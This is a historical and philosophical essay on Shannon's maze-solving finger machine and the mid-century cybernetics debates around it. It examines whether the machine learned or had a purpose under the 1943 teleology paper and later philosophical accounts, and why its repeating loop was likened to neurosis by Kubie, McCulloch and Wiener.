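The homeostat did have one advantage over Shannon's machine because it had to stay within a range rather than reach a goal. Shannon's machine kept its first successful route, however long, while the homeostat's settings were tested for as long as it ran. Ashby noted in 1942 that it hardly matters if a system stops at an arrangement that is only partly stable. If a breakdown is likely, the system will soon break down and try another arrangement, and if a breakdown is unlikely, there is little to worry about.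 The homeostat therefore tends to lose fragile settings and keep robust ones, although it has no record of which are which.

Even so, the objection applies more strongly to the homeostat. Shannon's machine also lost old solutions, but it could add to its stored directions over several runs, and some of them could stay useful after a small change to the maze. The homeostat kept a successful setting, but its failed trials contributed nothing to that setting. Bigelow had good reason to call Shannon's machine a learning device and to doubt that Ashby's was one, but he didn't have good reason to treat the homeostat as no better than a ball falling out of a box.

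### Ashby's notes on maze machines

Ashby looked into maze-solving machines during the same visit to the United States. The itinerary in his journal, on ashby.info (1952), lists Shannon at Bell Laboratories after the Macy conference, then Richard Wallace in Philadelphia. The preceding pages list Marvin Minsky, who had recently built SNARC, among the people in Boston. All three had worked on machines for running mazes, and Ashby's travels took him to them within a few weeks.

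He wrote separate entries headed "Wallace's Maze-solving Computer" and "Shannon's mechanical brains". Wallace had built his computer that year as a model of what he already called "machine learning". The Cyberneticzoo page *maze solving computer* quotes his definition of learning as the ability to modify a response to a stimulus because of past experience. The homeostat would easily meet this definition, since a past failure makes it respond differently to the same push. Like Ashby's answer to Young, though, the definition doesn't require the response to improve.

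A few pages later, Ashby returned to his argument with Bigelow. He wrote that Bigelow had been "very insistent" that random searching had no virtue compared with systematic searching. Bigelow was right for a small search. If one position in 25 works, trying them in order takes 13 trials on average, while picking at random, with repeats allowed, takes an average of 25. In larger searches, the advantage stays at about a factor of two unless the searcher knows something about where the answer is likely to be.

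Ashby replied that a supposedly systematic search through more than 10<sup>15</sup> possibilities is random for the portion actually searched. At one trial a second, the whole search would take over 30 million years, so any real searcher covers only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and it is a matter of luck whether that fraction includes the answer. Shannon's rule avoided this problem because the finger searched the squares of one maze, not all the possible mazes or memory settings.

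## Whether the machine had a purpose

Bigelow was strict about what counted as learning, but he had earlier been more willing to call machines purposeful. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that some machines are purposeful in themselves, whatever people use them for, and proposed a test for identifying them. Nobody applied this test to the finger machine in the published discussion of 1951, although Rosenblueth and Bigelow both attended the meeting. The test is hard to apply to this machine because the finger kept going until it touched the goal, as a purposeful machine should, but the goal did not guide it there in the way the three men had in mind.

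### The 1943 classification

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" came out of war work. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. With Rosenblueth, they looked for an analysis that would suit both machines and animals, so they considered only an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. By "behaviour" they meant any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. They divided behaviour into two kinds, then divided one of those in two, and so on.

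| Class | Requirement | An example that meets it | An example that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The object supplies the energy for what it does | A snake striking at a frog | A bird soaring on the wind |
| Purposeful | An observer may interpret the behaviour as directed at a goal | A snake striking at a frog | A clock |
| Teleological | Signals from the goal correct the behaviour while it is going on | A target-seeking torpedo | A snake striking at a frog |
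| Predictive | The object heads for where the goal will be | A cat chasing a mouse | An amoeba following a source |

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A clock has no goal in this sense because its hands move in an orderly way but towards no final state. A gun has none either, because the person firing it may have a purpose but could just as well fire it at random. A machine is therefore not purposeful merely because it is useful to somebody.

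"Teleology" traditionally meant explaining things by their ends, and scientists distrusted it because it seemed to put the cause after the effect. The 1943 paper gave the word a narrower meaning. Behaviour is teleological if it is controlled by the error, which is the difference between the object's present state and the final state. A torpedo that has drifted left of its target steers right, steering harder the further it has drifted. The drift comes before the correction it causes, so teleology in this sense does not put the cause after the effect.

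The paper's best evidence for treating animals and machines together was that feedback control can fail in much the same way in both. If a machine following a moving light overshoots, the light pulls it back so strongly that it overshoots the other way, and the swings can grow until it misses altogether. Patients with a damaged cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head, have a similar problem when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control this kind of feedback.

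The paper appears to contradict itself. It classes the snake's strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the strike is too fast for the snake to correct, but it also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, reconciles the two passages by distinguishing signals that start an action from signals that keep correcting it. The sight of the frog starts the strike but has no effect on it after that.

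### Taylor's objections and the reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, attacked almost every step of this classification. He pointed out that a motionless object would show "behaviour" by this definition if the things around it moved. He also noted that the paper he was criticizing never defined "correlation". The word ordinarily means only that two things are mutually related, and it is hard to think of a process that does not end with its parts related in some way.

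His most memorable case, as Malapi-Nelson describes it, was a ship pulling in a torpedo tied to it by the nose. The rope corrects any drift and the torpedo eventually reaches the ship, yet nobody would call the torpedo purposeful.

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied to Taylor that October in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object". According to Malapi-Nelson, they dismissed some of his objections as merely verbal and thought he still held a Newtonian view of causation. But the torpedo on the rope is a problem of definition, which newer physics doesn't resolve.

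Rosenblueth and Wiener could simply have answered that the torpedo's behaviour is passive, because the ship supplies the energy, and that the 1943 paper counted only active behaviour as purposeful. But as Nahas points out, in the same reply they changed the classification to allow passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle. That makes it difficult to exclude a torpedo pulled in by a ship, since the needle is also moved by an outside force, the earth's magnetism.

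Rosenblueth and Wiener's own example was more persuasive. In a passage quoted in *The Things We Do*, a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a driver. The man would have to dodge in the same way.

In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that his critics had cleared up some of the difficulties, and he accepted their complaint that he had never defined purpose. He proposed that a thing behaves purposefully if it desires something and acts in a way it believes will achieve it. The belief need not be conscious. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had not thought about it. Taylor took the idea from an earlier paper by Ducasse, *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*. Ducasse had agreed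 with a colleague that explaining behaviour by its purpose was "not so intrinsically despicable" as people often thought.

Taylor also argued that nobody could identify the goal of a lifeless process without tacitly assuming human purposes, since any result can be called the goal once it has happened. He added that the thesis was old. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had proposed something nearly identical in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among his examples. Stevenson Smith, who later built the mechanical rat with Ross, had described many such cases in 1914, but he wrote only of self-adjustment and did not call them purposeful.

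The car example shows that an observer can predict a machine's movements by treating it as having a target. It doesn't show that this is all people mean by "purpose", and Taylor was right to object. But his own definition makes it almost impossible to settle a disputed case by observation. The finger machine's stored directions might barely qualify as a "belief" in his broad sense, since they guide the finger without any thought, as the man's trust in his chair guides him. It is much harder to find anything in the relays that would count as a desire.

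### Applying the definition to the finger

The finger's behaviour was active, because the machine's motors moved it. It was also purposeful in the 1943 sense, because it ended when the finger reached a definite spatial relation to another object. The motors ran until the finger touched the goal pin, the metal piece that marked the goal, and then stopped, whereas a clock has no such stopping point.

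The classification becomes doubtful at the next step. Suppose an operator runs the six-square maze described earlier twice, with the finger starting in square 4 and every remembered direction at north. The maze is the same each time, but the pin is first in square 6 and then in square 5:

```
1 --- 2 --- 3
|     |     |
4     5     6
```

With the pin in square 6, the finger visits squares 1, 2, 5, 2, 3 and 6. With the pin in square 5, it visits 1, 2 and 5, and stops. The first three squares are the same. In any maze on the full-sized grid, the finger's moves before it touches the pin don't depend on which unvisited square holds the pin. A torpedo, by contrast, would turn differently if its target were somewhere else. This comparison follows the 1943 paper's rule that observers should ignore a machine's insides, because an observer only has to move the pin and time the finger's moves.

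The partitions did affect the finger's course, and in that sense the machine had feedback. But hitting a partition gave no information about how far away the goal was, since the finger could hit one in the square next to the pin or in the opposite corner of the maze. A child playing hot and cold hears "warmer" or "colder" along the way, but Shannon's machine got no such signal before the finger reached the goal.

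On the second run the finger went straight to the pin. The stored directions determined each move before the run began, so the pin had even less influence on the finger's path, although the run looks more like aiming. Rosenblueth and colleagues had described a similar case, a machine that somebody has set to run into a lamp although it cannot detect light. They classed it with the snake, as purposeful without feedback. The finger machine was not predictive either, since the circuit did not extrapolate the path of anything.

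By the stricter wording of "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), the machine reached goals without being teleological. It had even less contact with its goal than the snake in the paper's example, which sees the frog before it strikes.

### Reversing the feedback

Shannon told the Macy meeting that reversing the sign of the machine's feedback loops did no harm, which supports this conclusion.

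The sign of a feedback loop determines whether a correction reduces an error or adds to it. Suppose a torpedo is 8 metres off course and its steering removes half of the error every second. The error falls to 4 metres, then 2, then 1. If the steering is connected backwards, it adds half of the error every second, and the torpedo is 12 metres off, then 18, then 27. Any system that works by reducing its distance from a goal fails if the sign is wrong. A thermostat connected backwards, for example, heats a hot room and lets a cold one get colder.

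Shannon was presumably talking about the circuits that determined which way the finger turned. Reversing those would have been harmless. Under the search rules, a finger that turned clockwise after a collision instead of counterclockwise would still try every side of a square in a fixed order, and the proof that it reaches the goal would still hold. In the six-square maze with the pin in square 6, a finger that turns clockwise goes through squares 1, 2 and 3 to the goal in four moves instead of six, because it happens to miss the dead end. In the mirror image of that maze, the finger that turns counterclockwise takes the shorter route.

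So the signals that steered the finger were not error signals. If they had measured its distance from the goal, reversing them would have driven it away from the goal. Because the machine did not measure that distance, it also could not overcorrect and swing ever more widely around the goal, as the badly damped light-follower does.

### What the pin controlled

A good reply to all this is that the pin provided negative feedback as the 1943 paper describes it, in which signals from the goal "restrict outputs which would otherwise go beyond the goal". Contact with the pin stopped the motors, which would otherwise have carried the finger into the next square.

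McCulloch, who chaired the Macy meeting where the finger machine appeared, had treated stopping as the mark of purpose in a paper published the year before. "Purposive acts cease when they reach their ends," he wrote in *Machines That Think and Want*, adding that only negative feedback behaves in this way. In his view, the error can be as simple as "not there yet" and "there". The finger machine kept working while it was "not there yet" and stopped when it was "there".

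The sign of this loop did matter. If Shannon had reversed the stopping circuit, the motors would have run only while the finger was touching the pin. The finger would have stayed wherever the operator put it down, except on the goal, which it would have left. His remark about harmless reversals can't have covered this part of the machine.

The move counter strengthens the reply because the 1943 definition requires signals that alter behaviour while it is going on. When a learned route failed, the counter switched the machine to the exploration strategy after 24 moves without the finger touching the pin, so the lack of contact changed what the machine did in the middle of a run. This answers the possible objection that the contact signal came too late because it only ended the behaviour. A signal with two values was also enough for the homeostat, whose switches responded only to whether a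 needle had reached its limit.

The reply partly succeeds. The goal controlled whether the machine kept searching and, after a failure, which strategy it used, but it never controlled which direction the finger moved. Anyone who calls this teleological also has to apply the term to very simple machines, such as a toy car that runs until its bumper hits a wall and presses a switch.

The strict reading is also awkward because it excludes some of the clearest cases of human purpose. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* mentions the search for misplaced car keys, in which people know what they want and usually get it. The keys send out no signals that could guide the search. According to the essay, past experience guides it, not a future event. People look in their coat pockets because they have found keys there before. The finger machine had no such experience on its first search, but it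 resembled the person looking for keys more closely once it had learned a route.

### A maze without a goal

At the Macy meeting, von Foerster asked what would happen if there was no goal. Shannon answered that the machine would settle into repeating a path through every square. Frank called this "all too human", and Brosin brought up George Orwell, the author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

In a maze without loops, it is possible to work out exactly what the finger does. It can return to a square only through the opening by which it last left, and it then takes the next open side counterclockwise. Once it has settled down, it therefore uses all the openings of each square in turn. In the six-square maze with no pin, the finger visits these squares after leaving square 4:

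```
1  2  5  2  3  6  3  2  1  4
```

After ten moves the finger is back where it started, and it makes the same ten moves again. The maze has five openings, and the finger goes through each of them once in each direction. A maze of 25 squares without loops has 24 openings, so the tour takes 48 moves. If the maze has loops, the tour can differ, but the finger still keeps returning to every square it can reach.

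A maze with no pin is a problem for the 1943 definition, which describes a goal as a relation to another object, because there is no such object. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the general difficulty that behaviour can be aimed at something absent. A cat may wait at a hole that the mouse has already left, and a prospector may spend years digging in a valley that contains no gold. Both are after something, but neither can be in any spatial relation to it. Frank's joke has some point here, since people often spend a long time searching for things that aren't there.

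An obvious fix is to define the goal by what would happen in other circumstances. By that definition, the machine was looking for the pin because the finger would have stopped if the pin had been in any square on its tour. This gives the right answer for the finger machine, and an operator can check it square by square.

But the repair depends on knowing what to test. Someone who had never heard of the pin could watch the finger go round for an hour and decide that the machine was patrolling the maze, since every move would fit patrolling as well as searching. This is a version of Taylor's complaint that people have to supply the goal of a lifeless process themselves. It is less damaging than he thought, because putting a pin in the maze would soon show whether the machine was searching or patrolling, but an observer would need some reason to try a pin rather than another object.

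### Moving the goal after learning

The goal can also exist but not be where the machine learned to find it. Suppose the machine has learned the route from square 4 to the pin in square 6. The operator then moves the pin to square 5, leaves the partitions alone and puts the finger back in square 4. The finger takes 31 moves to reach the pin, although the shortest route takes only three.

| Moves | Strategy | Squares visited |
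|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Goal strategy | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 to 24 | Goal strategy | 6, 3, 6, 3 and so on, ending in 6 |
| 25 to 31 | Exploration strategy | 3, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 5 |

The stored directions take the finger to square 6, where it finds nothing. The only way out is north, back to square 3, where the stored direction is still south, so the finger goes back and forth between the two squares until the counter runs out. The finger then starts a new search and enters square 5 on the seventh move. On the way, it passes twice through square 2, right beside the pin, without turning towards it.

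The goal during the first 24 moves is unclear. The finger went past the pin after two moves and spent the next 22 going to the wrong place. It reached square 6 on its fourth move, but instead of stopping, it left and came back ten more times. Under the 1943 definition, this behaviour does not count as aiming at the pin, because the pin's position had no effect on it, or at square 6, because arriving there did not end it.

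Scheffler explained learned behaviour by past events instead of future ones. A baby may first cry because of discomfort, and its mother comes. Later it cries in order to bring her, and this description is right even when she is out, because the explanation is that crying brought her before. In the same way, the finger goes to square 6 because an earlier search ended there, at the pin.

This is the most natural account, and it also fits Carr and Watson's rats, which ran into a wall where there had once been a passage. But it covers only learned behaviour, so it can't explain in what sense the finger was looking for the pin on its first run, when there was no earlier success to refer to.

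### Persistence and flexibility

Other philosophers tried to define goals by the pattern of behaviour, without requiring signals from the goal or a history of learning. R. B. Braithwaite, at Cambridge, argued in the 1940s that goal-directed behaviour can be recognised by its ability to reach the same end in different circumstances and by different routes. Ernest Nagel, at Columbia University, developed a similar account in *The Structure of Science* (1961). On his view, a system is directed towards an end if, when something disturbs it, other changes in the system compensate.

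Nagel saw that this could count too many things as purposeful. A pendulum pushed aside returns to its lowest point from any position, but few people would say that it is trying to get there. He therefore required that the disturbance and whatever compensates for it be able to vary independently. A pendulum fails this requirement because the force that brings it back depends entirely on how far it has moved.

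Shannon's machine does well by these standards. In the six-square maze with the pin in square 6, the finger can start in any of the other five squares, and the relays for those squares can hold any of 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024, combinations of directions. The finger reaches the pin from all 5,120 starting conditions. The machine also meets Nagel's extra requirement, because an operator can change either the partitions or the relays without changing the other, so the two are independent until the finger starts to move.

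These accounts classify both the machine's search and the person's search for car keys as goal-directed, even though the pin did not steer the machine. Their weakness, at least in a maze, is that flexibility is easy to achieve. The walls keep the finger inside, so a finger that turned at random would also reach the pin from all 5,120 starting conditions, given enough time. By Braithwaite's test, the random finger would be nearly as goal-directed as Shannon's, although only Shannon's follows a method.

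### Whose goal it was

In the plainest sense, the goal was the operator's. Shannon or another operator put the pin into one of 25 sockets, and the machine had no means of preferring one socket to another. Rosenblueth and colleagues had written that a person who lifts a glass of water chooses the purpose but not the movements, which the muscles carry out automatically. The finger machine's motors likewise carried out a purpose that the operator had chosen.

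The fact that the machine's goal came from outside doesn't settle whether it had a purpose, because one part of a living body can set the goal for another. McCulloch compared the stretch reflex, which holds a muscle at a certain length, to the governor of a steam engine. The brain selects the muscle's length "for its own ends", just as a person sets the engine's speed by adjusting a link on the governor. If goals set from outside didn't count, the reflex would have no goal either.

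The machine's goal could also differ from Shannon's, even if it existed only because of his. When he shut the mouse version in a single square for the film, he wanted to make a joke that depended on the mouse failing to reach its goal. He moved the partitions in New York to show the machine discarding its old solution, so a failed run suited him.

On Braithwaite's and Nagel's accounts, the goal belongs to the machine, because the changes that compensate for a disturbance happen in its circuits. It makes no difference who built it or why. In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright took the opposite approach to functions, proposing that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why it is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the heart's function, and the thumping noise hearts also make is not.

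Shannon's relays likewise both clicked and stored directions, but he put them in the machine because they stored directions. He made the finger skip the side it had entered from because this cut the search to about a third. Wright's account gives a definite answer to what the machine was for. It also avoids confusing the machine with a night watchman, because Shannon built it to find a goal, not to patrol a maze. But each of these explanations depends on Shannon's reasons.

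The accounts differ in two hypothetical cases. If an identical set of relays and motors came together by accident in a scrapyard, it would find the pin just as well. Braithwaite and Nagel would have to say that it had the same goal as Shannon's machine, but on Wright's account its parts would have no function. If a wire came loose in Shannon's machine and the finger stopped moving, Wright could still say that the machine's function was to find the goal and that it was broken, whereas on Braithwaite's and Nagel's accounts a motionless finger is not directed at anything.

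The disagreement arises partly because people were answering different questions. The encyclopedia article *Teleology* treats goal-directed activity separately from function, and the finger machine shows why that is sensible. Whether its activity was directed at a goal at a given time depends on how the finger moved and what would have made it stop, while its function depends on why Shannon built it.

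Wright's kind of explanation can, however, account for one part of the machine's behaviour without referring to Shannon's intentions. After the first run in the six-square maze, the finger leaves square 2 to the east. Shannon built the circuit that stores directions, but he did not choose this one. The machine kept it because going east led to the pin. If it had led nowhere, the finger would have returned to square 2 and the machine would have replaced the stored direction with another. The strongest case for saying that the machine had a goal of its own therefore rests on the stored route rather than the search that produced it.

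Some critics would reject even that. Nahas sides with philosophers who objected in the mid-twentieth century that only an agent can have a goal, and that cybernetics had left the agent out. On this view, a knife has a purpose only because people make or use it, while a living thing acts for its own growth and survival. The 1943 paper cannot express this difference because it classifies only outward behaviour, and a rat and a machine may move through a maze in the same way. A rat starves if it never finds the food, whereas the motors of Shannon's machine kept running and its lamp stayed dark if its finger never found the pin.

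## Why a repeating loop was called a neurosis

The machine could keep running to no purpose if somebody changed a maze it had already learned. At the Macy meeting, Shannon moved the partitions so that the remembered directions sent the finger from square A to B, C, D and back to A. Hayles quotes him as saying that the machine had established "a vicious circle, or a singing condition". The neurophysiologist Gerard called it a neurosis.

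### The demonstration

A single search can't leave a loop in the stored directions. Shannon's loop was possible because it mixed directions from two runs. This can happen, for example, in a maze of nine squares with the goal in G. Between the first diagram and the second, the operator moves one partition from between A and D to between D and G.

```
First maze          Changed maze

C --- B --- E       C --- B --- E
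|     |     |       |     |     |
D     A     F       D --- A     F
|           |                   |
G --- H --- I       G --- H --- I
```

If every direction is initially north, the finger's first run goes from A to B, C, D and the goal. On the next run, in the changed maze, it follows the same directions as far as D and hits the new partition. It turns counterclockwise from south to east, finds that side open and goes back into A. The relays for D now hold "east", so the finger keeps circling through A, B, C and D without touching anything.

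After six circuits of four squares, or 24 moves, the move counter returns the machine to exploration. The finger goes north to B again, but this time it leaves B to the east instead of in the remembered direction. It then passes through E, F, I and H and reaches the goal six moves after it resumed exploring.

Shannon took up Gerard's word and told the meeting that the machine had an "antineurotic circuit", which his typescript had called a "discouragement circuit". Mead asked whether it acted after the machine had repeated itself a number of times, and Shannon said that the finger would break out after it went around the loop about six times. Savage remarked that the machine could not recognise that it was "psycho", only that it had been going on too long.

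Gerard probably meant "neurosis" as a joke, since a year earlier he had scolded the group for turning comparisons into statements of fact. But several people in the group had seriously proposed that neuroses were loops of this sort. Hayles points out that McCulloch and Pitts had used Shannon's phrase "singing condition" for neurosis in an earlier talk. Shannon may not have taken it from them, because telephone engineers commonly used "singing" to describe a circuit that howls from feedback.

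### Kubie's closed circuits

Lawrence Kubie, the only psychoanalyst who regularly attended the Macy meetings, began as a neurologist. Godoi, in *A Psicanálise Cibernética de Lawrence Kubie*, describes a 1930 paper in which Kubie tried to explain movements that patients can't control, such as those of an epileptic fit. Kubie suggested that nervous excitation might travel round a closed path in the brain. Muscles would contract each time the excitation passed through an area that controls them, and relax while it passed through "silent" areas. The movement could then repeat without any new stimulus.

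By 1941 Kubie was a psychoanalyst, and in "The Repetitive Core of Neurosis" he argued that people are neurotic when they cannot stop themselves from repeating an act. The historian Jean-Pierre Dupuy credits this paper with tracing neurosis to closed circuits of nerve cells. Godoi found only one mention of a closed circuit in the paper, and it concerns repetition in the nervous system generally.

At the sixth Macy meeting, in March 1949, Kubie suggested that reverberating circuits, in which nerve cells keep re-exciting one another, might explain tics, compulsions and obsessive thoughts. He defined neurosis as repetition that a person is compelled to continue for unconscious reasons, and he thought that unconscious processes, unlike conscious ones, did not learn from experience. He added that a person might live without visible suffering in familiar surroundings and break down when those surroundings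 changed unexpectedly. Shannon's machine similarly ran without a fault until he moved the partitions.

### McCulloch on burning pain

McCulloch had become a fierce critic of psychoanalysis by 1949, according to the American Society for Cybernetics, but he agreed with Kubie about the circuits. In *The Neural Network*, Halpern quotes him telling a 1948 conference that he and his colleagues had treated the brain as a Turing machine, an idealised computer. He said this machine had to do whatever a brain must do "if it is only to go wrong and have a psychosis".

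McCulloch's most detailed example was causalgia, a burning pain that can follow damage to a nerve. He explained it to British and American psychiatrists in a 1949 address, *Physiological Processes Underlying Psychoneuroses*. When someone puts a hand in scalding water, nerves carry pain signals to the spinal cord, and other nerves carry signals back that move blood away from the skin. This normally protects the hand and reduces the pain signals, which makes it negative feedback. In a damaged nerve, however, the outgoing signals can leak into the fibres that carry the burning sensation. The feedback then becomes positive, because the response increases the pain that set it off.

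A very small stimulus is then enough to drive the circuit to its maximum. If activity grows by half on each trip round the circuit and cannot exceed 100 units, an initial signal of 1 unit reaches that limit after 12 trips and a signal of 10 units after six, and both stay there. McCulloch said that patients with causalgia could not distinguish heat, touch and pain in the affected area, because everything produced the same maximum of burning.

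The activity could also outlast its original cause. While the injury was recent, blocking the circuit at any point might end the pain. Later the activity continued inside the spinal cord, and amputating the limb only left the patient with a painful phantom limb. Eventually the activity moved to the brain. McCulloch thought these properties described Kubie's "repetitive core" more exactly than Kubie had, although a neurosis began in the circuits that direct people towards what they want. He used the same idea to explain repression. The patient's memories were intact, but everything that used to bring them back now set off the neurotic response instead.

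McCulloch treated neurotic patients by having them breathe a mixture containing 30 per cent carbon dioxide, which he hoped would halt the circling activity long enough for normal activity to take over. Of his first 117 patients, 79 were still well about four years later. He thought this was too many to attribute to suggestion, but the figure is hard to judge without knowing how many would have recovered anyway. Even if the treatment worked, that would be weak evidence for circling activity, since the gas affects the whole brain.

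### Wiener on worry

Wiener gave the subject a chapter in *Cybernetics* (1948). He opened it by saying that he was not a psychiatrist and did not attribute any particular illness to a particular defect in the brain. He was interested in disorders that doctors called "functional" because they could find no damage to the tissue. These didn't surprise him, because a working computer consists of its instructions and stored information as well as its parts, and someone who examined only the parts might miss what was wrong. He suggested that functional disorders were basically diseases of memory.

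He thought part of that memory consisted of signals circulating in the brain. Normally these signals died out, but in an anxious patient they might draw in more and more nerve cells until too few were left for ordinary thinking. He called this "malignant worry" and compared it to a fast computer stuck in a circular process that nobody can find a way to stop.

Engineers had three remedies for a computer stuck in a repeating loop. They first cleared its stored information. If that failed, they shook the machine or gave it a large electrical pulse, and as a last resort they disconnected the faulty part. Wiener compared these remedies to sleep, shock treatment and lobotomy, an operation that cuts off part of the front of the brain. He suspected that lobotomy was fashionable partly because it made patients easier to look after.

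The counter in Shannon's machine was a gentler remedy than any of these. It ended the loop but left the old directions in the relays, and in the nine-square maze the finger then needed six moves to get from A to the goal. Switching the machine off would also have ended the loop, but it would have cleared the relays, and the finger would have needed 12 moves.

### Neurotic sheep and cats

Psychologists had also been producing what they called experimental neuroses in animals since Pavlov's time. One of them, Howard Liddell, was a guest at the Macy meeting where Kubie spoke in 1949. McCulloch described Liddell's work with sheep in his address that year. A metronome warned the sheep that a barely perceptible electric shock was coming, and the sheep lifted a foreleg. The task was easy, but when the signal and shock came every one or four minutes for a few weeks, the sheep became disturbed. At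 the one-minute interval their legs stiffened and their pulses slowed, while at four minutes they trembled, panted and had fast pulses. The reaction could last at least five years without further shocks.

McCulloch thought telephone operators had suffered in a similar way. Women at busy switchboards, who had to respond to one signal after another, developed racing hearts, sweaty hands and nightmares. He said the cost of caring for them had helped persuade the company to introduce dialling. If he was right, relays like those in Shannon's machine had taken over a job whose repetition made people ill.

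He also described two experiments with a clearer threat. The psychiatrist Jules Masserman taught cats to perform an action for food and then blew air in their faces when they performed it. The cats stopped eating, fought against going into the box and became unsociable. Curt Richter poisoned rats once and then made them choose among foods, some containing a little of the poison. The rats clung to the wires of their cages, even in their sleep, and kept doing so for at least sixty days after Richter stopped using poison.

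### How far the comparison holds

Like these cases, the finger's loop is repetitive, and different starting points lead to the same useless behaviour, as different sensations all led to burning pain in McCulloch's patients. In the changed nine-square maze, the operator can start the machine's second run in any square except G, where the goal is. The finger goes to the goal from H, but from the other seven squares it ends up in the loop.

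The machine can also stay stuck after the cause is removed. If the operator puts the partition back between A and D while the finger is going round, the original route is open again, but the relays for D no longer hold "south". The finger finds "east" blocked, turns north into C, and follows C's old direction back into D. It shuttles between those two squares, next to the goal, until the counter stops it. Richter's rats likewise kept protecting themselves against poison that was no longer there.

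Causalgia and malignant worry, however, were supposed to grow, whereas the finger went round at the same pace each time and drew in no additional relays. "Vicious circle" therefore describes the loop better than "singing condition", which suggests a howl that gets louder.

Shannon's machine also had no conflict, because it had one goal and nothing to avoid. Kubie's 1941 paper, by contrast, traced compulsions to mixed feelings within the family, and Masserman's cats had reasons both to approach the food and to avoid it. There is also no reason to think that the loop distressed the machine, since it changed only where the finger went, whereas the sheep's hearts raced even while they slept.

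Kubie proposed in 1941 that neurosis means only that something cannot stop repeating itself without help. By that definition, "antineurotic circuit" was quite an accurate name for the counter, which let the machine stop repeating itself on its own after 24 moves. Without the counter, the machine would have met Kubie's definition, because its finger would have gone round until somebody stepped in.

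Savage was right that this repair involved very little insight, but Shannon could have built a machine that detected the loop itself. Under the goal strategy, the finger always leaves a square in the same direction as last time unless somebody has moved a partition, so if it enters any square twice in one run, it is in a loop. With one extra relay for each square to record where the finger had been, the machine would have caught the loop after four moves instead of 24. That would have taken 25 relays, while storing a count up to 24 takes only five.

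Such a machine would still have detected only a repeated square. F. L. Golla, who chaired McCulloch's 1949 address, said that living beings could "objectify themselves", or make themselves the object of their own thought, and that no mechanism ever could. McCulloch replied that machines already had ideas and purposes, so it should not be very hard to design one with reflective knowledge of its own thinking. Twenty-five extra relays would have been a very small step toward that kind of knowledge.

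### The psychiatrists' objections

D. A. Pond, a London doctor who also heard the address, saw the main gap in McCulloch's theory. An injured nerve explained how the feedback in causalgia became positive, but most neurotic patients had no injury. McCulloch answered that repeated activity made a circuit more sensitive, as practice does when someone learns the piano, but admitted that nobody knew how.

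Shannon's loop is a better answer to part of this objection. Every relay and motor in the machine was working properly. The machine looped because it was following directions that had been correct in one maze but were wrong in another. This is what Wiener meant by a functional disorder, and the loop shows that a mechanism can have one, though not that human neuroses arise in the same way.

Another doctor at the address, Denis Hill, said that the reverberating circuit left a lot unexplained. Kubie came to a similar view. At the Macy meeting of March 1952 he spoke about emotions and feedback, and by Godoi's account he tried to show the engineers and physiologists how much psychology complicated their explanations. He doubted that emotions could be reduced to quantities and warned that machines might not be perfect models. When a listener asked whether a change in blood pressure could measure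 anger, the discussion ran into the problem that nobody had defined anger well enough to measure it.

The best reply to Kubie is that a model can be useful without being complete. Shannon's loop leaves out emotion, but it shows that repetition can continue without any, so a psychiatrist cannot infer a hidden conflict merely from the fact that a patient keeps doing something useless. The loop also supports Kubie's caution. If a machine without feelings can repeat itself, repetition can't be what distinguishes a neurosis from a stuck gramophone record, and the emotion that the model leaves out is what makes people seek treatment.

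In *The Neurotic Process As the Focus of Physiological and Psychoanalytic Research* (1958), Kubie still described the neurotic process as the place where organic and psychological approaches to behaviour meet, and he did not conclude that psychoanalysts should ignore the brain.

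## How the audience, Bell Laboratories, the press and historians described the machine

People at the Macy meeting described the finger machine in many psychological terms, including Gerard's "neurosis." Some were shorthand for what the relays did, some came up in questions about the circuit, and others were jokes.

| Speaker | Word or phrase | What it referred to | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | "remembers" | The relays still hold the last exit from each square | Shorthand |
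| Shannon | "decides" | The circuit selects the next side to try | Shorthand |
| Teuber | relearn | Whether the old directions still help in a changed maze | Question |
| Savage | "trying to utilize" | The circuit still reads the old directions | Question |
| Savage | "psycho" | The counter registers only that a run has gone on too long | Question and joke |
| Gerard | neurosis | The finger repeats a loop | Joke |
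| Frank | "all too human" | The finger tours a maze that has no goal | Joke |

Most of the words Shannon used for the machine are easy to match to something its circuit does. When the machine "decides" where to go, the circuit reads two relays and applies the turning rule. He also used "think", which doesn't match any particular part of the circuit. He presumably meant only that the machine was applying its rules.

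Savage's phrase "trying to utilize" was a good guess about the circuit, though it sounds as if he was crediting the machine with effort. Shannon had just told Teuber that the machine could not use its old information after a failed run, and Savage supposed that it was still trying to. In a sense he was right, because the exploration strategy still starts from the stored direction.

The printed record doesn't show whether Gerard smiled when he said "neurosis", or whether Shannon hesitated before "think". The lack of objections to "remembers" is just as hard to interpret. Rosenblueth and Bigelow had objected to mentalist terms when Birch used them about animals at the same meeting, but the record shows neither of them objecting to this one, although Bigelow questioned Shannon about other things. Bigelow may have found the word harmless because anyone could ask Shannon which relays did the remembering.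 He probably wasn't holding back an objection, since a year later he readily agreed that the machine was a learning device.

### The editors' note

No one calls the machine a rat in the published discussion, but the volume's editors, Mead, Teuber and von Foerster (1951), did in their introduction, *A Note by the Editors*. They wrote that its mechanics were "strikingly similar" to what some learning theorists believed about rats and other living things, though the fascination of watching "Shannon's innocent rat" did not come from any obvious likeness to a real one.

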